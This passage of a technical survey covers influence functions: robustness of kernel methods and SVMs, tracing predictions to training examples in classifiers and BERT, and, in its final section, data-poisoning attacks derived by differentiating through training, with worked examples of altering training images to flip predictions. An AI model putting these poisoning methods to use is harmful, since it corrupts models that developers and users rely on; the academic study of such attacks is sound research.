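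IC(z) = −2λS⁻¹f − L′(y, f(x)) · S⁻¹Φ(x)

The operator S takes the place of the Hessian. It turns a function g into another function,

Sg = 2λg + mean of L″(Y, f(X)) g(X) Φ(X)

The second term of the influence curve is the upweighting formula, since L′Φ(x) is the gradient of the point's loss. The first term arises because moving probability to z takes weight from the existing data but leaves the penalty at full strength, so the whole fit shrinks slightly. This term is the same for every z. (It disappears if the penalty counts as part of each point's loss, as it does for Koh and Liang.)

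Without the penalty, S would have no usable inverse, because a sample of n points provides curvature in at most n directions, while the function space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many. The penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so S⁻¹ can multiply the length of a function by at most 1/(2λ).

In infinitely many dimensions, an operator with no flat directions can still lack an inverse. Christmann and Steinwart therefore prove that the data's part of S is compact, which means that operators with finite-dimensional output can approximate it as closely as desired. A theorem called the Fredholm alternative then guarantees that S has an inverse if it sends only the zero function to zero. S meets this condition because λ is positive and a convex loss never has negative curvature.

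### When the influence is bounded

Only the second term of the influence curve depends on z. As in least squares, it is the product of a factor for the residual, L′, and a factor for the point's position, S⁻¹Φ(x). The length of Φ(x) is √k(x, x), which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel at every x. A bounded kernel thus limits the effect of a point's position, as the position weights do in Mallows's regression estimator, and the influence can be unbounded only if L′ is unbounded.

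The main result assumes that the kernel is bounded and continuous, and that the loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable in the prediction. The loss and its derivatives must also grow slowly enough for their means to exist. Under these conditions, the influence curve exists, and it is bounded if the slope of the loss is bounded. For regression with a Gaussian kernel, a loss that depends only on the residual, and responses that can take any value, the influence curve is bounded only if the slope of the loss is bounded.

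| Loss | Gaussian kernel | Linear kernel, unbounded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, regression | unbounded | unbounded |
| Logistic, regression | bounded | unbounded |
| Squared, labels ±1 | bounded | unbounded |

The slope of the squared loss is twice the residual, so an extreme response can have unlimited influence. The logistic loss for regression behaves like squared loss near zero, but its slope never exceeds 1. In classification the responses cannot be extreme, so even the least-squares SVM has bounded influence with a Gaussian kernel. With a linear kernel, influence is unbounded in all three rows because the length of Φ(x) is the length of x. As in Huber regression, limiting the effect of the residual does not protect the fit from remote inputs.

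Christmann and Steinwart illustrated this with 101 simulated points, with x running from −5 to 5 and y equal to x plus normal noise. They compared squared loss with the ε-insensitive loss of support vector regression, which ignores residuals below a tolerance ε and grows linearly beyond it. With a Gaussian kernel and no outliers, the two fitted curves were almost the same. When they moved one point to (−2, 100), the squared-loss curve changed much more than the ε-insensitive one. They then returned to the original data and added as many as three points at (100, 0). These points had a large effect with a linear kernel, but the predictions with a Gaussian kernel remained stable.

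Bounded influence does not guarantee a good prediction far from the data. If an input x has practically zero similarity to every other input, the fitted value at x depends only on the points at x. Suppose a point at such an x has response 100 and 1 per cent of the weight, and λ = 0.05. The fitted value at x is 16.7 with squared loss and 0.1 with logistic loss. The logistic fit hardly reacts to the point, so its prediction is poor if 100 is the correct value. Christmann and Steinwart conclude that one cannot generally hope for robust predictions where there are few or no training points.

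They also proved a bound that does not involve a derivative. If the slope of a convex loss is at most c, moving a fraction ε of the probability to any point changes the fitted function by at most

2εc√K/λ

in length, where K is the largest value of k(x, x). The bound holds for any ε between 0 and 1 and for losses with kinks. For a Gaussian kernel and c = 1, adding one point to reach a sample of n can change no prediction by more than 2/(λn). With 1,000 points and λ = 0.05, that is 0.04.

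The bound is looser when λ is small, but the method can learn arbitrary relationships only if λ approaches zero as the sample grows. For losses that grow linearly, Christmann and Steinwart prove that the method does learn them if λ approaches zero more slowly than 1/√n. The effect of one bad point then still vanishes, but the bound on the effect of a fixed fraction of bad points grows without limit.

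Contamination with very long tails is a separate problem because the method minimizes a mean loss. Mixing in any fraction of a distribution with an infinite mean can make that loss infinite for every function in the space. Christmann and Steinwart suggest minimizing the median loss instead, which they expect to be more robust but harder to compute.

### Cross-validation for kernel methods

Learning theorists call a method stable if leaving out any one point changes the loss at that point by an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) relates this stability to robustness. The median is stable whenever the population median is unique. The mean is stable for normal data but not for Cauchy data, whose largest observation grows about as fast as the sample size.

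They also used influence curves to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation. If the other points share its weight, removing a point corresponds to ε = −1/(n − 1) in Hampel's mixture. The prediction without the point is therefore

f(x) − IC₁/(n − 1) + IC₂/(2(n − 1)²) − …

where IC₁ is the influence curve of the prediction at x, and IC₂ is the corresponding second derivative.

For squared loss, each term can be calculated from the previous one using the smoother matrix, which, like the hat matrix in regression, turns the responses into fitted values. The point's diagonal entry in this matrix, h, is its leverage. Debruyne and colleagues calculate the first few terms exactly. In the remaining terms they keep only the point's effect on its own prediction, which leaves a geometric series. Including that series is equivalent to dividing the last calculated term by 1 − h.

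The four-point line is a hard test because n is so small. With a linear kernel and λ = 0.5, the fitted slope is 1.41 and the leverage of (4, 8) is ½.

| Estimate of the error at (4, 8) when the fit omits it | Value |
|---|---|
| Residual from the full fit | 2.38 |
| One term | 3.84 |
| One term, divided by 1 − h | 5.31 |
| Two terms | 4.36 |
| Two terms, the second divided by 1 − h | 4.88 |
| Exact refit | 4.65 |

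The division overshoots here because it ignores the point's effect on its neighbours' predictions. Ignoring this effect matters less in larger samples because the method divides it by n − 1 at each step.

The savings are greater for the Huber loss, because every refit requires solving nonlinear equations. Debruyne and colleagues used the approximation to choose the method's settings, including the Huber loss cut-off, so the data determine how robust the fit is. They judged each choice by the absolute errors on the left-out points, because a few outliers could have dominated the squared errors. They report good results even when the data contain outliers. Koh and Liang also cite a 2014 paper by Liu and others among the work that applied influence functions to robustness and fast cross-validation in kernel methods.

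### Losses with a kink

Deriving the influence curve requires a second derivative of the loss, which the hinge loss lacks at a margin of 1. The ε-insensitive loss, the Huber loss and the pinball loss, which is used to estimate quantiles, also lack one at their kinks or joins. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, treated these three regression losses with a weaker kind of derivative.

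An ordinary derivative approximates a small change in a function by a linear map. A Bouligand derivative also approximates the change by a map D, but D only has to satisfy D(ah) = aD(h) for a ≥ 0, so D(−h) need not equal −D(h). For example, at a margin of 1, raising the margin leaves the hinge loss at zero, while lowering it slightly raises the loss by the same amount. The hinge loss therefore has no ordinary derivative there, but it has the Bouligand derivative D(h) = max(0, −h), where h is the change in the margin.

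The Bouligand influence function uses a Bouligand derivative to describe how an estimator changes under contamination. When it exists, it equals Hampel's influence curve. Bouligand derivatives obey a chain rule and have an implicit function theorem, so the derivation also works for some losses with kinks. The formula is the same, except that Bouligand derivatives replace L′ and L″.

Christmann and Van Messem prove that this influence function exists and is bounded if

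- the kernel is bounded and continuous
- the loss is convex, with bounded first and second Bouligand derivatives
- the mean absolute response is finite
- λ exceeds half the largest second derivative times K^1.5
- the Bouligand derivative approximates the gradient of the regularized risk closely throughout a neighbourhood of the fit.

For the Huber loss, the last condition holds if no response has a positive probability of lying exactly where the quadratic and linear parts meet. The condition on λ is more restrictive. With a Gaussian kernel, it requires λ > ½, ten times the value used in most of Christmann and Steinwart's examples.

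The result for the pinball and ε-insensitive losses has a more serious problem. Their second derivatives are zero away from the kinks and their second Bouligand derivatives are zero everywhere, so S reduces to multiplication by 2λ. But the average of many losses with kinks in different places can be smooth and curve upward. Suppose we fit a constant to standard normal responses by minimizing the mean absolute error plus a penalty with λ = 0.05. The formula gives every response above zero an influence of 1/(2λ) = 10, but the true influence is 1/(2 × 0.399 + 0.1), or about 1.11. Most of the curvature comes from the density of the responses at the kink, 0.399, which also appears in the influence curve of the median.

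Christmann and Van Messem's conditions exclude this example. They require the probability of a response in an interval of length a to shrink faster than a, whereas for normally distributed responses it shrinks in proportion to a. No distribution can satisfy this requirement as stated, because it applies at every distance from the fitted curve. If we cut any interval into N equal pieces, the requirement limits their total probability to an amount that goes to zero as N grows, so every interval would have probability zero. The influence of one point on these methods is still limited, because Christmann and Steinwart's bound needs no such condition.

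### The hinge loss and its smoothed version

Koh and Liang encountered the same lack of curvature when they trained a linear SVM to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST. They set the derivatives at the hinge loss's kink to zero and used the ordinary influence formula. The hinge loss then contributed nothing to the Hessian, leaving only the penalty's curvature of 0.01 in every direction. The formula therefore multiplied every gradient by 100 and considerably overestimated the effect of removing a training image.

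The formula fails, for example, when we fit f(x) = θx with the hinge loss and λ = 0.1 to four points at x = 1, three with label 1 and one with label −1. The minimum is at θ = 1, exactly at the kink for the three points with label 1. Removing the point with label −1 doesn't move the minimum, because the other three already have zero loss and raising θ can't reduce it further. But the Hessian is 0.2, which comes entirely from the penalty, so the formula predicts that θ rises by 1/(4 × 0.2) = 1.25.

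Koh and Liang replaced the hinge loss, only for calculating influence, with

t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

where s is the margin. This approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. For small t it has almost no curvature except near a margin of 1, where the curvature reaches 1/(4t). Points close to the kink therefore resist changes in the parameters, as they do in the actual SVM.

| Loss in the influence formula | Predicted change in θ |
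|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.25 |
| Smoothed, t = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Smoothed, t = 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Smoothed, t = 1 | 0.53 |
| Actual change | 0 |

For the MNIST classifier, Koh and Liang kept the SVM's fitted parameters and compared predictions made using the smoothed loss with the results of retraining on the original hinge loss. They chose a random misclassified test image and removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1, and they found a similar pattern for other test images. Too much smoothing makes the predictions worse because points far from the kink then also contribute curvature.

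Many neural networks contain similar kinks because they use the rectified linear unit, max(0, u), as their activation, the function each unit applies to its input u. Koh and Liang suggest training such networks as usual and smoothing the kinks only when calculating influence. The SVM experiment supports this only indirectly. A penalized SVM has a single minimum, and its kinks are in the loss itself, so ignoring them removes all the curvature that comes from the data. In a network with a smooth loss, the loss still contributes curvature where the activations are linear, but a change in the parameters can move many units across their kinks at once. The convolutional network that Koh and Liang retrained to check their influence estimates used the smooth tanh activation, so that comparison did not test the suggestion.

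## Tracing neural network predictions to training examples

Before 2017, most studies of influence measured how much one case affects the fitted model as a whole. Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Influence Sketching* for a malware detector they trained on 2.3 million Windows programs. In 2017, Koh and Liang instead measured how much each training example affects a single prediction, and showed how to calculate this without forming the inverse Hessian.

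The malware detector was a logistic regression with 98,450 features, so its Hessian would have had nearly 10 billion entries. Wojnowicz and colleagues reduced the features to 5,000 by multiplying the data by a random matrix, and argued that this roughly preserves the leverages. They could then calculate a version of Cook's distance for every program in about an hour and a half. Removing the 10 per cent of programs with the highest scores and retraining lowered accuracy on new programs from 99.47 to 90.24 per cent. Removing the same number at random lowered it only to 99.45 per cent.

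They also used the scores to look for wrong labels. Among programs labelled clean, about 31 per cent of those with ordinary scores came from highly trusted vendors, compared with 5 per cent of the most influential 0.1 per cent. They then inspected the ten most influential programs that the model had classified as malicious despite a clean label, and judged eight to be malicious or suspicious. They did not inspect less influential programs for comparison, so we can't tell how many such programs a search without influence scores would have found.

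### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

The formula for the influence on a test loss contains H⁻¹, but for a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead solve one linear system for each test example to find the vector

s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂)

and then take its inner product with the gradient of every training example, with the sign reversed.

Finding s requires only products of H with a vector v, which take much less computation than H itself. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction v. For the four-point line, the gradient is 7.5θ − 11.25, so moving θ by v changes it by 7.5v. A method Pearlmutter published in 1994 calculates such a product for one training example in about the time needed to calculate the gradient.

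Koh and Liang describe two ways to get from these products to s. One turns the linear system into a minimization. With v as the test gradient, the function

½tᵀHt − vᵀt

has gradient Ht − v, so its minimum is at t = H⁻¹v = s. The method of conjugate gradients searches for this minimum in a sequence of directions that do not undo each other's progress. In exact arithmetic it needs at most p steps, and a good approximation usually takes far fewer. But every step goes through all n training examples.

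The other way, due to Agarwal and others, uses a single random example at each step. It is based on the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

which converges if the curvature in every direction is positive and no greater than 1. (If the curvature is too large, one can scale down the loss and correct for this at the end.) The calculation starts from v and repeats

new estimate = v + (I − Hᵢ) × old estimate

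where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on a randomly drawn training example. Since the Hᵢ average to H, the estimate approaches H⁻¹v on average. Later papers call this method LiSSA.

The four losses have curvatures of 1, 4, 9 and 16, which average 7.5. At the test point (5, 6), the line fitted to all four points has a test gradient of 7.5, so s = 7.5/7.5 = 1. Dividing the losses by 20 makes every curvature less than 1. If every step used the average curvature, the estimate would reach 0.99 after nine steps. When each step uses a random point instead, the estimate is correct on average, but a single long run typically misses by about 0.4. Averaging ten runs reduces the typical error to about 0.12.

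On the ten-digit MNIST regression, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps each. These runs took 50,000 Hessian-vector products on single examples, fewer than the 55,000 that one conjugate gradient step needs to cover every training image. One run gave noisier results but still identified the most influential images.

The recursion converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the scaled curvature in some direction is 0.001, removing 90 per cent of the error there takes about 2,300 steps. If the curvature is negative, as it can be in a deep network, the error grows. Koh and Liang therefore added damping, a positive multiple of the identity matrix, to the Hessian of a network that had not converged.

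### Fish, patients and spam

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 images per class. One was Inception v3, a deep image-recognition network with pre-trained weights; they trained only its top layer. The other was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, for which they used the smoothed hinge loss. They chose a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly and calculated the influence of every training image.

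In the support vector machine, a training image had less influence the greater its pixel distance from the test image. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, nearby dogs mostly harmed it, and distant images had almost no effect, so the model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour method. In the Inception model, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and both fish and dogs could help or harm the prediction. Koh and Liang took the two most helpful images as a sign that this model had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish.

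Some of the training images that most helped the Inception model classify a test image of a fish were dogs. This follows from the formula for logistic regression, in which a training image with the opposite label helps when its H⁻¹-weighted inner product with the test image is negative. Training the model to label such an image "dog" also pushes its prediction for the test image towards "fish".

The comparison shows that two models can reach the same answer from different training images, but it is weak evidence about deep networks. Training only the top layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression to features the network has already computed, which is a convex problem. The influence scores also leave out the pre-training images, which determined those features. The interpretation in terms of clownfish is based on a few images for one test case.

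In their next experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately created a fault in the training data. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, with data on about 20,000 patients and 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the four who remained had been. The model trained on the altered data wrongly classified many children in the test set.

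For one of these misclassified children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the fourth made it better. A further calculation showed that much of this influence came from the feature marking a patient as a child. This feature would not have stood out in an inspection of the model's coefficients, because 14 other features had larger coefficients.

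The four children stood out so clearly because the other patients provided almost no information about the coefficient for being a child. In regression terms, the children were high-leverage cases. The test favours the method, since a real mismatch between two hospitals might involve thousands of patients who each have a little influence. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation.

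In the third experiment they looked for wrong labels in a set of 4,147 emails. They flipped a random 10 per cent of the labels, trained a logistic regression to recognize spam, and simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. To rank the emails without using test data, they calculated the influence of each email on its own loss. This self-influence has the size

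∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

and, divided by n, estimates how much the loss on an email would rise if it were left out of the training data.

Across 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking emails in order of self-influence found the errors faster than checking in order of training loss, and both were faster than checking in random order. Accuracy on test emails also recovered fastest with self-influence.

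Self-influence combines the size of an error with the position of the example, as Cook's distance does. In the four-point data, (2, 1) and (4, 8) both have a training loss of 2, but their self-influences are 2.1 and 8.5. This probably helps because an unusual email with a wrong label pulls the model towards itself, which lowers its own loss. But randomly flipped labels are easier to find than many real errors. If people consistently mislabel one kind of email, the model can learn the mistake, and each wrong label then has a low loss and little influence.

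### Word vectors and text classifiers

Other researchers soon applied the method to quantities besides the loss on a test example. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) traced gender bias in word vectors to the training documents that contributed to it. They used GloVe, an algorithm that gives each word a vector based on how often it occurs near other words. They measured bias by comparing how close words for science and for the arts are to male and female words.

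GloVe has too many parameters even for the random recursion, so they let only the word vectors change when calculating influence and held the algorithm's other parameters fixed. The Hessian then splits into a separate block for each word, which was 200 × 200 in their larger experiment. For each document, they needed to consider only the few dozen words in the bias measure.

Researchers tested the predictions by removing sets of documents and training new word vectors. The predicted and actual bias scores had a squared correlation of at least 0.985 in every setting. Many of the sets came from the extremes of the predicted ranking, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The approximation also underestimated changes large enough to reverse the bias. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) nevertheless treats this agreement as strong evidence that the approximation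 can replace retraining.

In a set of simple Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents with the largest predicted effect on the bias score lowered it by 40 per cent. Removing ten documents chosen by a simpler method based on word counts lowered it by only 4 per cent. Articles selected using GloVe also affected a different algorithm, word2vec, whose bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11 after the removal of 10,000 *New York Times* articles, less than 1 per cent of the total.

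Most of the 50 most influential *New York Times* articles had content that fit their effect on the bias. Obituaries of male scientists increased it, while an article about women in astronomy reduced it. But many of these articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their groups. The vector of a rare word depends on few documents, so a handful of them can change the whole score. Brunet and colleagues recognized this as a weakness of the bias measure. An article's influence on the score therefore does not measure how biased the article is.

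Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to BERT, a language model then widely used to classify text. They fine-tuned its last four layers on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks. One was judging whether a review was positive or negative, and the other was textual inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Scoring all 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

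They compared the results with saliency maps, which score each input word separately by how much it affects the prediction. For reviews, the two methods largely agreed. Training examples that shared the most important word with the test review tended to have more influence. They found the opposite for textual inference, which they attributed to the answer depending on relations between words.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the model took a shortcut by assuming that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. One test pair consisted of an active and a passive version of the same statement. The training pairs that most influenced the model's prediction for it had little connection to it in meaning, but the two sentences within each pair shared many words. They then measured how much more common such overlap was among the most influential training pairs,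 both helpful and harmful, than among the rest.

| Test pairs | Strength of the overlap pattern (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| Complete overlap, model predicts "follows" | 3.28 |
| Complete overlap, model predicts "does not follow" | 3.30 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.65 |

Han and colleagues concluded that the model responds to overlap even when it predicts that the sentence does not follow. But the pattern is equally strong whether or not the prediction agrees with the shortcut, and it could arise because high-overlap test pairs have gradients similar to those of high-overlap training pairs. Han and colleagues warned that finding a feature in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the high-overlap pairs and check whether these predictions change.

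*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses the gradient and Hessian to judge whether a prediction is reliable. The method estimates how much the prediction would vary if the model had been trained on different data, much as the infinitesimal jackknife does. Schulam and Saria reported that it detected inaccurate predictions better than existing tools for checking a model after training. Using it this way does not require interpreting individual training examples.

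### Cause, similarity or outlier

Koh and Liang presented the examples with the highest scores as the ones "most responsible" for a prediction. If the approximation is accurate, a high score indicates a causal effect, because changing the example's weight and retraining would change the loss on the test example. Most people would take the word "explain" to mean more than this.

Removing the most helpful training example for a prediction can have very little effect. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a logistic regression on MNIST and removed the most helpful training image for each of 100 test images. The test loss rose by 0.0106 on average, which is like multiplying the probability of the correct label by 0.99. In the BERT experiments, removing the most helpful 1,000 of 10,000 examples lowered the model's confidence by an average of 6 per cent for reviews and 12 per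 cent for textual inference. Most predictions therefore depend on many training examples, and the top few explain only a small part of each prediction.

A low influence score doesn't show that a training example was unimportant. If the training data contains near-copies of the example, removing just one may barely change the prediction for a test image, even if that prediction depends entirely on the group.

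The scores also favour outliers, because examples with a high training loss tend to have large gradients. An example that moves the parameters a long way will affect almost every prediction. Barshan and colleagues found that the same few mislabelled or unusual images came up as the top "explanation" for many test images.

They proposed dividing the influence of each example by the size of its effect on the whole model. One version of the score is

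relative influence = |∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)| / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖

The denominator is the distance the parameters move per unit change in an example's weight. The formula follows from finding the example whose reweighting could change the test loss most while moving the parameters no more than a fixed small distance. A second version instead limits the expected squared change in the model's losses and gives similar results.

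Suppose H is the identity matrix and the test gradient is (1, 0). An outlier with gradient (3, 10) has an influence of 3, and an ordinary example with gradient (1, 0.1) has an influence of 1. Their relative influences are 0.29 and 0.995, so the order reverses, because most of the outlier's effect is in a direction that does not matter for this prediction. Relative influence measures how well the direction of an example's effect agrees with the test gradient, regardless of the size of the effect. With a single parameter, as in the four-point line, relative influence is the same for every point.

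Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, using the MNIST regression and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of object photographs.

| Model and score | Different training images selected | Mean probability the model gives to their labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence | 2,704 | 0.17 |
| MNIST, relative influence | 8,582 | 0.93 |
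| CIFAR-10, influence | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, relative influence | 8,264 | 0.92 |

A network that classifies surnames by language shows the difference. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the ordinary scores selected Russian names such as Tokovoi and Nasikan, which the model had misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence selected Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other Russian names ending in "kov".

These examples look more convincing, but that may be because they resemble the test input. If so, a nearest-neighbour search would work as well. The examples with the highest relative influence overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 26 to 35 per cent for MNIST and by less than 6 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network, so the two searches return mostly different examples.

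The retraining experiment is less conclusive. Removing the image with the highest relative influence raised the test loss by 0.0084, compared with 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour and 0.0106 for the image with the highest ordinary influence. The standard errors are about 0.0025, so 100 test images are too few to rank the three methods with confidence. The effects on the rest of the model differ much more clearly, with removal of the image with the highest ordinary influence changing the losses on the training data about ten times as much as removal of the one with the highest relative influence.

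I think relative influence serves a different purpose from the original score and is not a more accurate version of it. A developer looking for faulty data needs to see the outlier, because it affects the prediction. Relative influence is more useful for finding out what the model treats as similar to the test input. Barshan and colleagues also said that the choice depends on the purpose. They expected users to find their examples more intuitive but did not test this with a user study.

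### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

The experiments from 2017 to 2020 used models that are tiny by current standards, so they are best read as demonstrations of what the method could do. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) lists selecting training data, generating new data and finding wrong labels as recent uses of influence functions. The computing resources required are still a major obstacle. Each training example has a gradient as large as the model, so storing the gradients of 10,000 examples for a model with a billion parameters takes 40 terabytes, at four bytes per parameter. Much of the newer work therefore compresses the gradients. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri keep only a random selection of the gradient entries.

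They repeated the search for wrong labels on a larger scale, flipping 20 per cent of the labels in several text-classification tasks and fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa. The recursion that Koh and Liang used scored between 0.48 and 0.67 at finding the errors, where higher is better. Leaving out the Hessian scored between 0.61 and 0.81, and was better than the recursion in all eight comparisons. Their compressed version scored between 0.79 and 0.94. The results for some tasks varied considerably between runs, and the recursion might have done better with different settings, such as the scaling and the number of steps. But a poor approximation to H⁻¹ can evidently be worse than none, even on the kind of task where influence functions had looked most useful in 2017.

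## Data poisoning by differentiating through training

The wrong labels in these experiments were random, but an attacker who contributes training data can choose examples that do more damage. Data poisoning means manipulating a model's training data to serve an attacker's goal, for example to raise the fitted model's error rate on all new data or to change its prediction for one chosen input. It is a practical concern because developers often train on web pages, emails and uploaded files that anyone can supply.

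### Poisoning as bilevel optimization

The attacker controls some of the training data D but not the parameters, which depend on D only through the fit. The attacker's problem therefore contains a second problem:

choose D to maximize A(θ̂), where θ̂ minimizes the average training loss on D

Here A measures the attacker's success, for example the loss on a test point. This is bilevel optimization, because the objective of the outer problem depends on the solution of the inner one. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) gave a general version in which the attacker minimizes both the distance between the fitted model and the model the attacker wants, and the size of the changes to the data, since large changes are easier to notice.

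Bilevel problems are hard in general, and trying different data sets would require refitting the model for each one. If the training loss is smooth and convex, however, θ̂ minimizes it exactly when the gradient at θ̂ is zero. The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative of θ̂ with respect to the data, just as it does with respect to the weight on a training example.

### The gradient with respect to a training input

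Suppose the attacker changes the input x of one training point z = (x, y) and leaves its label alone. The point contributes ∇L(z, θ̂)/n to the gradient of the average loss. When x changes, θ̂ has to move to keep the total gradient at zero, so

H · dθ̂/dx + ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)/n = 0

The matrix ∇ₓ∇L contains mixed second derivatives. They measure how the point's gradient with respect to each parameter changes as each component of x changes. Solving for dθ̂/dx and applying the chain rule gives

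dL(z_test, θ̂)/dx = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) / n

Many papers leave out the 1/n, which doesn't affect the direction. The product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient is the same vector s as in the ordinary influence calculation, so the methods that avoid forming H⁻¹ also work here.

For the four-point line, the mixed derivative is 2θ̂x − y when x changes and −x when the response y changes. At the test point (5, 6), s = 1, which gives these rates.

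| Point | Change in test loss per unit of x | Change in test loss per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1) | −1.25 | 0.50 |
| (3, 3) | −1.50 | 0.75 |
| (4, 8) | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving (3, 3) to (2.5, 3) should therefore raise the test loss by 0.75, but after refitting, the loss rises by 0.84. An attacker can tolerate this error because they usually take a small step, refit the model and calculate a new gradient, so each gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction.

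Following the gradient can still lead the attacker to a poor solution. Starting from (3, 3), the search over x stops near x = 0.85 with a test loss of 4.1. The highest loss is 19.9, near x = −25, but to get there the search would have to pass through x = −2, where the loss is zero. If the attacker can change the response instead of x, the loss has no upper limit.

The formula requires an input that can vary continuously, so it does not apply to word counts or labels. Koh and Liang's method of moving weight from a training example to an altered copy would cover these too, but they did not test this in an attack.

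### The same gradient from the conditions for an SVM

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already derived such a gradient in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They started from the conditions that an SVM's solution must satisfy and did not mention influence functions.

A linear SVM minimizes ½‖θ‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses. Leaving out the intercept, its solution is θ = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. The coefficient αᵢ is zero for points beyond the margin, C for points that violate it, and between 0 and C for points exactly on it. If the attacker moves a violating point with label y by a small vector u, its term in the sum changes by Cyu. As long as no point changes group, the coefficients of the points on the margin adjust to keep those points there, so θ changes by Cyu minus the part that would have moved those points off the margin.

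The influence formula gives the same answer. The gradient of a violating point's loss is −Cyx, so the formula predicts a change of H⁻¹Cyu, where H is the Hessian of the whole objective. To calculate H, we can smooth the kink in the hinge loss and let the smoothing go to zero. In this limit, the points on the margin contribute infinite curvature in every direction that would move them off it. The other directions have only the penalty's curvature of 1. H⁻¹ therefore removes the same part of Cyu and leaves the rest unchanged.

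For example, let C = 1 and suppose the only point on the margin is at (1, 0). Moving a violating point with label 1 by (0.1, 0.1) changes θ by (0, 0.1), because any change in the first component of θ would move the point at (1, 0) off the margin.

### Experiments with convex models

Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 against 1. They assumed the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and can add a point and choose its label. They trained each SVM on 100 images. The attack started from an image with the wrong label and changed its pixels to increase the loss on 500 other images. In their example runs, adding one such image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The same mislabelled image with its original pixels raised it much less.

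The added image was about 1 per cent of the data, and the model had to estimate 784 pixel coefficients from about 100 images, so a single point could have a lot of influence. The changes were also easy to see. For instance, the lower part of a 7 became straighter and more like a 1.

Mei and Zhu also assumed an attacker with full knowledge, but theirs changes existing data so that training produces a chosen model. In data on 1,600 wines, the attacker wanted an SVM to rate quality by alcohol content alone. The bilevel method reached this goal with smaller changes to the data than a simpler method, 370 compared with 515 on a measure based on the squared changes. When the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", the figures were 232 and 390.

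The third example shows that the best attack depends on how the size of the changes is measured. A regression of the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year, from 1900 to 2000, has a slope of about −0.1 days a year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. If the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, the best attack adds 0.1(t − 1950) days to the figure for each year t, which changes no figure by more than 5 days. If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the best attack changes only the last figure, by about 170 days. Checking the most remote points would expose the second attack but would probably miss the first.

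### Nearly invisible changes to one image

Koh and Liang attacked their classifier of dogs and fish, an Inception network of which they had trained only the top layer. The attacker knew the whole model and could alter existing training images but not their labels. Each altered image had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so the two looked identical.

The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. The attack targeted each of these 591 images in turn, changing a few of the 1,800 training images to try to flip the prediction.

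| Training images altered per test image | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% (335 of 591) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

Each test image required a different altered training set. In a separate experiment, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test pictures of the same dog.

The attack changed the pixels by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features that the top layer receives, the change was about as large as that average distance. The frozen layers magnified it, so a check of the features might detect the attack even though a person looking at the images could not.

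The most effective image to alter contained both a dog and a fish. The model gave its label a probability of 77 per cent, and the next lowest figure in the training data was 90 per cent. For logistic regression, the mixed derivative is

∇ₓ∇L = −qyI + q(1 − q)xθᵀ

where q is the probability given to the wrong label. Both terms are small when q is small, so changing an image that the model already fits well has little effect.

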